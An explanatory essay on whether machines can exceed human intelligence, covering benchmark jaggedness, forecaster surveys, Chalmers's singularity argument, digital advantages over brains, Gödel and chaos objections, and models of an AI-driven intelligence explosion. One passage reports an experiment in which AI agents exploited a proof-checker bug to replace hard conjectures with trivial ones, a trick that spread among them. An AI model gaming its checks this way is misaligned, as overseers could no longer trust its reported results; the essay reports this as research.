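A benchmark measures how well a system does tasks like those in the test, under that test's scoring rules. Inferring general ability from the result assumes that different abilities go together. They are fairly well correlated in people, so an employer can assume that someone who passes a graduate chemistry exam can also follow simple instructions. The assumption is much less safe for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that match experts on professional examinations but fail at some basic tasks, and that struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and with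 languages that are rare in their training data. Even within one field, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether an AI can do it. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Benchmarks also over-represent work that is easy to score. Mazeika and colleagues began with 64 categories of freelance work and ended with 23. They dropped search-engine optimisation because a client has to wait to see whether it worked, and tutoring and project management because they involve dealing with other people. They point out that an agent with a perfect score could still be worse than people at the excluded work. AI is likely to be weakest at that work, so the average across tests probably overstates its ability.

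A test on which people can score 100% cannot distinguish a system slightly better than people from one vastly better, because both get full marks. METR's scale is also less reliable towards the top, because the human times for long tasks are more often estimates. The Remote Labor Index leaves more room above human level because it also rates agents on the Elo scale used in chess. Freelancers are fixed at 1,000, and an agent at 1,400 would win ten out of eleven comparisons with them. But someone would still have to judge work better than any professional's, which becomes a serious problem once the work is hard to follow.

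### Measuring unevenness

Researchers call this pattern of peaks and gaps "jaggedness". In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure it. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the average score of a human comparison group and divide by that group's standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. They cap results at 3 standard deviations above or below the human average so that one extreme task can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's results across tasks. It is zero for a model that beats people, or loses to them, by the same margin on every task.

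The worked example uses two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics exam for strong school students, who averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the students' average. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2%, and the model scored 41%.

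| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

From one generation to the next, the model went from below average to above average at the puzzles, and its performance on the two tests became more even. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tests could hardly support more than that. Some of the apparent smoothing also comes from the tests' maximum scores. Full marks would give only 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47, no matter how much further above average its ability was in one than in the other.

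Whether AI exceeds people in every domain depends on its lowest result, not on the average or the index. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a system that exceeds people in 80% of domains. It could be close to exceeding them in all domains or very far away, depending on what is in the remaining 20%.

### What forecasters expected

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. But they gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every human occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of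 tasks, so the second date should not be seven decades after the first. The researchers evidently didn't have a stable forecast in mind, and the dates are better evidence of which way opinion was moving than of when machines will reach either level of ability.

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of them and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but had still predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

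Cotra had a similar experience. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that was much too conservative. The later measurements are too noisy to show how far off her guess was.

This is a good reason to doubt claims that a particular benchmark will go unbeaten for years. It is weaker evidence that AI will surpass people in every domain, because the forecasts we can check are mostly about tasks with measurable results, where AI companies have been best at making progress.

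### Gaps that close, or gaps that last

On one reading, the gaps are temporary. An agent that delivered 8-second videos in 2025 has successors that match professionals on two projects in five, and visual puzzles went from a weakness to a strength in one generation of models. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the time horizons differed widely, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that field is between six and seven doublings behind, or about four years at the 2019 to 2025 rate. If both horizons kept growing at that rate, the field would stay just as far behind software, but AI would still eventually outperform people in it.

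On the other reading, some gaps do not close. Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain jagged, much better at some tasks than others, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) models larger systems that improve on average but still have high error rates in some areas. Even with uneven progress, AI could surpass people in every domain that matters unless it stalls below human level in at least one. That is most likely to happen where nobody can supply a quick and reliable reward.

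The disagreement is therefore largely about how far skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Results on the Remote Labor Index lend the optimists some support, since human evaluators judge whole projects, including their design, and scores have still risen sixteenfold. Results on METR's judgement tasks favour the sceptics, but the tasks are new, and a single round of results cannot show a trend. If models start to produce tests that METR's researchers want to use, without being trained on that task, the case for a lasting gap will be much weaker.

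## Arguments that machines can be more intelligent than humans

Gaps between AI and people in some fields might close with time, or something might prevent machines from ever closing them. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that nothing in principle prevents it. He wrote his argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Two of them take machines past human level:

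1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after they do, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

A further premise, that such an AI would design much better successors, could be false even if both of these are true.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for the second. He also set aside what he called defeaters, such as wars, resource shortages or a decision not to build the machines. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half and said he would be surprised if it arrived within thirty years, but his argument does not depend on these dates.

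### Reaching human level

Chalmers expects human-level AI mainly because he thinks people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. He reasons that this is possible because the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to natural laws. An emulation that behaved much like a person would count as human-level AI.

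One objection is that the brain is not a machine because a nonphysical mind affects what neurons do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some views on which consciousness is nonphysical, but he finds little evidence for this one. Another objection is that the brain is too complicated to emulate. Chalmers replies with a rough estimate that scientists will probably simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allows another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more for the body and its surroundings.

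The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour, as the usual definitions of superintelligence do.

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this argument. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a trillion. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, so our existence is little evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. In a later reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that these doubts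 were serious enough to make emulation the primary argument.

AI companies took a different route, machine learning, which Chalmers had also listed as a possibility. The emulation argument shows at most that some machine could match a human, so evidence that trained networks can match one has to come from their performance.

### Going past it

Chalmers's argument that AI can go beyond human level relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as he points out, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same drawback, since a more faithful copy of an average person would still have average intelligence. Engineers would have to speed the copy up or alter it to get more than that.

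Machine learning is a much better candidate for an extendible method. Engineers can enlarge the network, give it more data or improve the learning procedure, and Genewein and colleagues note that performance has often improved predictably with such changes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough at this stage. If a method has produced a machine as able as an average person, it only has to be extended enough to produce one slightly more able than the ablest person.

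Anyone who denies that machines can be more intelligent than humans has to argue either that nothing can be more intelligent than people, or that more intelligent systems are possible but people can't build them. Chalmers doesn't rule either out, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

The biology of the brain supports him. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) identifies wiring as the main problem for primate brains as they get larger. If each of 10 units sends a fibre to every other, the brain needs 90 fibres, and with 100 units it needs 9,900. Real brains connect each unit to only some of the others, but wiring still takes up a growing share of the space. White matter, which is made of long-distance fibres, makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. In a primate brain of 3,000 cubic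 centimetres, it would make up about half. Longer fibres also delay signals.

Hofman estimates that a brain's processing power would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two and a half times the size of a human brain. He doubts that overheating or the size of the birth canal would stop brains from growing that large, since blood flow could evolve to cool them. His estimate may be very inaccurate because he extrapolates far beyond the brain size of any living primate. Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, but his estimate still leaves some room for brains of the same design to surpass ours. The limit comes from the properties of nerve fibres, which a machine does not have to use.

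### Digital systems and brains

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve. The table compares digital systems with the brain, using Hofman's figures and an estimate of the speed of human behaviour from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024).

| Advantage | Digital system | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Reads several books in seconds | Behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second |
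| Processing speed | Rises with faster chips, or more of them | Energy supply allows neurons to fire about 7 times a second on average |
| Memory | Memorises large parts of the internet | Perhaps 1.25 terabytes |
| Independence from hardware | Can move to a better computer | Stays in one skull |
| Exact copying | A copy starts with everything the original learned | Each child starts learning afresh |
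| Shared learning | Copies can pool what they learn directly | People have to explain things to one another |

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses typing to explain the figure of 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The rate counts only the information in the text, so hitting a key harder adds nothing. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Zheng and Meister found similar rates for activities as different as reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The senses take in vastly more. The 6 million colour receptors in one eye each send about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total.

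If we count a machine's writing in the same way as the typist's, a model that writes 50 words a second, at 5 characters a word, produces about 250 bits a second, which is 25 times the human rate of 10 bits a second. This comparison is fairer than the one in Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, which exaggerates the gap by comparing the human rate with the 8 million bits a second of a high-quality YouTube video. Most of those bits would not count under Zheng and Meister's measure. The measure also covers only what people do, so we can infer little from it about how much computation the brain does to produce that behavior.

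The gap in processing speed is larger. Bostrom points out that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. The brain's fastest fibres take 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the cortex, while a signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres in one millisecond. A whole network isn't the full million times faster, because each chip has to compute many neurons in turn.

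Suppose a machine thinks like a good researcher but 100 times faster. A working year of 250 days would take it 2.5 working days, or 20 hours, and since it doesn't sleep, it could finish within a day. But the experiments wouldn't speed up. If the researcher spent 50 of those 250 days waiting for cells to grow, the machine would need 2 days for the thinking and 50 for the cells, so it would finish the year's work less than five times as fast as the researcher.

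Memory is harder to compare. Hofman's 1.25 terabytes would fit on an ordinary hard drive. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound of about 100 trillion connections between neurons at 5 bits each, or roughly 60 terabytes. A data centre can store much more than either figure, but storage is useful only if the system can find and use the right item.

The ability to be copied may be AI's most important advantage, because each human expert takes decades to train. A company could train one digital expert and run a thousand copies the same afternoon. If each copy then learned from different cases, the company could average the changes to their parameters and apply the result to all of them. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether near-identical systems would gain as much from working together as human specialists do. They also warn that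 watching recordings of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn to make good ones.

Brains still have some advantages over computers. A human brain runs on about 15 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can use around a thousand. Data centres can also be slowed by their wiring, when moving data between chips takes longer than the calculations.

These advantages multiply whatever ability a system already has. They would not make a stupid system clever, and Vinge noted that a sped-up dog would still think like a dog. But a machine that matched experts at some kind of work would probably soon surpass them. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count.

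### Tenfold growth in effective compute

All six advantages grow with effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result to about a third each year. Together these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. They stress that each estimate is uncertain, and some published estimates of the gain from algorithms are as high as 6 times a year.

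If effective compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of 10 billion. For every copy of a model that can run today, 10 billion could then run, which is more than the number of people on Earth. But spending, which drives part of this growth, could hardly keep increasing 2.5 times a year for that long. It would end up about 9,500 times higher, far beyond the output of today's whole world economy.

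The other two factors would have a large effect even if spending didn't grow. Together they give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, and Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious 4. At that rate, an AI job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Ten times the effective compute does not necessarily produce ten times the intelligence. If each fixed improvement in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, repeated tenfold growth brings only steady progress. Adding computing power to a bad method may also achieve very little. A chess program that tried every possible continuation would run out of time on any computer, and strong programs win by skipping unpromising continuations.

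### How training can pass its teachers

A system that learns by copying people can do a little better than they do. For example, if three doctors each make the right diagnosis 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a system that follows the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if all three share a mistake, the system will repeat it.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without using human games. It started with the rules and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network gave each legal move a probability and estimated who would win. The program then looked ahead, mainly along the moves the network favoured, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. After these games, training adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the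 search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results.

Suppose AlphaZero's network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that it wins. Training then raises that probability. In similar positions later, the network rates the sacrifice highly from the start, so the search can look further ahead. Repeating this cycle took AlphaZero beyond the best human players in chess, shogi and Go. The rules determined who won each game, and no step relied on human opinions about good moves, so nothing in the process limited AlphaZero to human level.

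Training by reward on checkable problems relies on a similar advantage, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is correct. A model might attempt a hard problem 100 times and succeed three times. Rewarding those three successes is enough to train the model, even if nobody at the company could have solved the problem. If all 100 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them, so the problems have to be near the edge of what it can do.

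The search or the check is essential because, as Genewein and colleagues note, models that repeatedly train on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse. But a check can fail. In an experiment they describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected and organised a boycott. Rewarding whatever that checker accepted would have trained the agents to cheat.

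Self-play and checkable problems are of less help in diplomacy or literary criticism, where nothing keeps score so reliably.

### Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers have argued that mathematics shows people to be superior to machines. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that if a set of rules for proving theorems is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and could be applied by a computer, then there are truths it cannot prove. For each such set of rules he constructed a statement, G, which amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules are consistent, they cannot prove G, so G is true.

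J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people must be more than machines because, whatever theorem-proving machine someone builds, a person can see that its Gödel sentence G is true, but the machine cannot prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later made a similar argument.

The argument has a gap. A person can know that G is true only if they know that the machine is consistent, and nobody could check this for a program as complicated as a human brain. The machine can also prove that G is true if the machine is consistent, and the person has proved no more than that. People also contradict themselves, so it is doubtful that human reasoning is a consistent system.

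Chalmers thinks Penrose's argument fails, but he also offers a reply in case it succeeds. Penrose believes the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If it does, those processes are part of nature, and engineers could in principle build a device that uses them. The case for superintelligence doesn't require it to run on an ordinary computer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain doesn't work by following symbolic rules, and Chalmers similarly replies that artificial neural networks don't either.

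Selmer Bringsjord, another critic, argued that ordinary computers can never lead to superintelligence because they can never produce a machine of a mathematically more powerful class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class as an ordinary computer, so intelligence could vary greatly within that class. Even if a version of Lucas's argument succeeded, it would show only that people are better at recognising a peculiar kind of statement, not that they are better at chemistry or law.

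### The abstraction barrier

A more practical objection is that current systems learn mostly from text, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, price and infection. A model might learn to combine human concepts faster than any person, and remember far more of them, but never form a fundamentally new one. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit an abstraction barrier.

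Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but limited to what people knew before Newton and before industrialization. The model would have no calculus, no law of universal gravitation and no theory of electromagnetism. They think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

A model trained only on text from before Newton probably would not arrive at general relativity, but neither would a person locked in a library in 1650. More than two centuries of experiments and new instruments separate Newton's *Principia* from general relativity. A fairer test would be whether the model could derive Newton's law of gravitation from Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies. Nobody could run the original experiment at full size, because far too little text survives from before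 Newton. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed giving an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. In 2025 he said that AI clearly could not yet do this.

Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to Alexander Lerchner, one of their co-authors. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner argues that computation is not a physical process in its own right. On this view, a voltage in a chip counts as a 1 or a 0 only because an agent with experiences has chosen to read it that way, so running a program cannot by itself create consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also says the argument is mainly aimed at the claim that AI systems can be conscious.

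Even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, that would not limit what programs can do. He distinguishes having experiences from simulating the behaviour of something that has them, and a machine that perfectly simulated a great physicist would still produce the same physics. The abstraction barrier also requires the claim that only something with experiences can discover new basic concepts, which is the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

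AI's achievements so far don't settle whether machines can be more intelligent than humans. The philosopher Margaret Boden divided creativity into combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new way of thinking. Genewein and colleagues place most AI achievements in the first two categories. AlphaZero found strong moves without human examples, but people had given it the board and the rules. AI's proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 are stronger evidence of originality, though a proof can be new and very difficult without introducing a new basic concept.

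If the barrier does limit machines to human concepts, they might still surpass people by being faster, remembering more and running in greater numbers. To form new concepts, they might have to learn from raw measurements and test their ideas on the physical world, which would slow them to the pace of experiments. The barrier would also weaken the case that machines will become hard to understand, since they would be reasoning in terms that people already have.

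### Limits on any intelligence

Physics appears to leave plenty of room for machines to exceed the brain, though no machine could be all-knowing or all-powerful. Physics limits how fast signals travel and sets a minimum on the energy computation needs. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. At that limit, the brain's 15 watts could erase about 5 × 10^21 bits a second. If each brain operation erases one bit, that is some 50,000 times Bostrom's estimate of 10^17 brain operations a second. Present computers are nowhere near this efficient.

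The speed of light limits very large systems more than smaller ones. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway around the Earth by optical cable, at least 20 times as long as the brain's fastest fibres take to carry one across the cortex. A machine spread over the whole planet could store a great deal of knowledge, but its distant parts would have to work fairly independently.

Other limits come from mathematics. Playing provably perfect chess appears to require searching more positions than any computer could. This hardly matters in practice, because programs that search a tiny fraction of them already beat every human. Genewein and colleagues think the same may hold for many other problems that are too hard to solve exactly. Often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find one and run it. Complexity theory therefore rules out some perfect solutions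 but seldom shows whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure a particular disease.

AI may have less room to surpass humans at prediction. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson point out that a task can leave little room above human ability if it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nothing could do it well. They put many predictions about chaotic systems in the second group, because small errors in these systems grow exponentially.

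Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 5 degrees. If the starting error is 0.005 degrees, the forecast lasts about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measuring the starting temperature a thousand times more accurately adds only another ten days. Quantum physics also prevents anyone, however intelligent, from measuring the starting state perfectly.

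Heninger and Johnson note that neurons can behave chaotically too. If small uncertainties in a brain grow large enough to affect decisions, a superintelligence might be unable to predict what a person will do, which would make people harder to manipulate. They also think chaos could make brain emulation far more difficult, and perhaps impossible on an ordinary computer. This would be a problem for Chalmers's main argument. But an emulation does not have to think exactly what its original would have thought. One commenter on the post argued that a program could use random numbers wherever the brain relies on chaos, since random numbers could provide any predictable useful effect that chaos does.

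The same commenter objected that AI could surpass humans without having perfect foresight. An AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each running 100 times faster than normal, would still be unable to forecast the weather indefinitely far ahead, but it would be far more capable than humanity.

Another commenter pointed out that people often deal with chaos by controlling a system instead of predicting it. An expert pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it in places where the flippers can direct it. A more intelligent machine might do this in many more situations, as long as it could keep observing and intervening.

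## Whether AI that improves AI would move far past human level

Digital systems could overtake people in all the ways described so far and still be only moderately more capable. People who expect them to become far more capable usually cite I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers made this the third premise of his argument. He claimed that soon after AI surpasses the most intelligent human, there will be AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He reasoned that if engineers build a machine more intelligent than they are, it can design a better machine than they could. The best they could design was the machine itself, so it can design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

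The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, so there is no explosion even though each generation still improves on the last.

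Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. His example was Turing, who helped design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example isn't about intelligence. Both points seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

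It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He suggests replacing intelligence with any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. More recent work similarly models a quantity that researchers can roughly measure.

### A model of the feedback loop

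The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. The simplest version measures efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) says how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
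- β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the same labour always raises A by the same percentage per year. At β = 1, it raises A by the same absolute amount, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.

L depends on hiring while people do the research, but once AI does all of it, L depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run, a number proportional to A. Replacing L with A gives dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), and dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so progress speeds up only if r exceeds 1.

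Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if β = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 | 30 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
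| 1.5 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

When r is 1.5, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, S. Each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings after the first take 0.71 × S. The first takes 12 months, so S = 12 + 0.71 × S, and S is about 41 months. In theory, the software would become infinitely good in that time.

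In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives one reason why growth will not become infinite. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in rounds. In each round, somebody or something has to design a change, train or modify a system, and put the result to work. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds can happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could become infinite only if the time per round shrank towards zero.

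Growth could still accelerate for a while. In one scenario Ord finds plausible, progress speeds up as AI takes over the research and shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until it levels off at some ceiling.

Ord also notes that a model based on efficiency describes a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion, because the copies of a researcher multiply without necessarily becoming more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful. Nobody has yet modelled that process well, partly because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more intelligent one is worth.

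### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, but later ones take hours or days to catch. The number of drugs approved by US regulators per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one by the 2000s.

The best-known evidence comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It examined Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad reports its finding that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because companies put far more money and people into them. He doesn't think AIs doing research would escape this, because the difficulty lies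 in the problems, whoever works on them.

He is probably right about that, but the model already includes it. Any β above zero means that ideas get harder to find, and r can still exceed 1. In the case of Moore's law, research effort rose eighteen-fold over 43 years, which is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5. That figure is too high here, because Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment, not only people. But it shows that research can become much harder while its results grow faster than the effort. No explosion followed in the chip industry, where people still did most of the research.

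The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites Bloom's finding against forecasts of explosive growth. It also includes a similar reply from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still accelerate if the difficulty of finding ideas rises slowly enough. So the dispute is largely about the size of r.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried to estimate r for AI software. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, so r is 2 if efficiency quadruples. They measured effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with large uncertainty. The 90% interval for language models ran from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for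 the other two fields included values well below 1.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what these estimates would mean. Their many coauthors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements alone currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. From that starting point, if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

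This result is very sensitive to r. If β is 1 and r is 1.2, the lowest of the central estimates, the growth rate rises only as A^0.2. A tenfold speed-up then requires software 100,000 times better than today's, and reaching that level takes about two and a half years. If r is 1.9 instead, software 13 times better is enough, and that takes about nine months. A 13-fold improvement is easy to believe, but nobody knows whether a 100,000-fold one is possible on the same hardware, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits.

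The data behind the estimates are also poor. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature borrowed from computer vision. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power was growing quickly throughout the period. Some of the progress attributed to research may be due to larger computers, in which case r is too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

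Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. The company's computing budget grew about 3.7 times a year and its staff about 2.3 times. With computing weighted at two thirds, total research input grew about 3.2 times a year, while the efficiency of language models grew about 3 times. That puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold. This estimate leaves out academic research that OpenAI benefited from, and including it would probably raise r.

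### Computing power, data and time

AIs that do research need computer chips both to think and to run experiments. If a company suddenly had a million of these AIs but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to use the chips it already had.

Ho and Whitfill assume that computing accounts for two thirds of the research input, and use a common formula in which extra labour can partly make up for a lack of computing. Doubling the labour while computing stays fixed then multiplies the total input by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Accounting for computing in this way divides r by three, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, and the same historical data then imply that progress will fade.

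In other formulas, there is a hard limit on how much labour can speed up progress without more computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes one in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That would rule out anything like infinite growth, but a year's progress would still take only about 12 days.

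Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but their two models gave conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues say the data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody knows whether they must. Some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better research might improve those predictions.

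Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies increasingly rely on problems with checkable answers instead. AI research suits this method well, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, feedback is often slower and more expensive.

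The largest models also currently take three months or more to train, so a company that trained each model from scratch could fit in about four generations a year, however clever its AI researchers were. It might speed this up by repeatedly improving the same model, or by making training efficient enough for shorter runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much either would help.

Thorstad also describes physical and financial limits on hardware. The smallest parts of the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips are hard to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt that AI could quickly produce better and better hardware. They matter less for an intelligence explosion that happens entirely in software, which Chan and colleagues consider the most urgent kind because new software can be put to use almost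 immediately. Software has limits too. Thorstad suspects that some basic algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and Ord notes that even the best neural network could not learn skills that its training data hardly covered.

### How much AI research AI can do

The model assumes that AI does all the research. Partial automation speeds up research much less, because the work that isn't automated limits the overall pace. As Thorstad says, if nine tenths of a process becomes instant and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.

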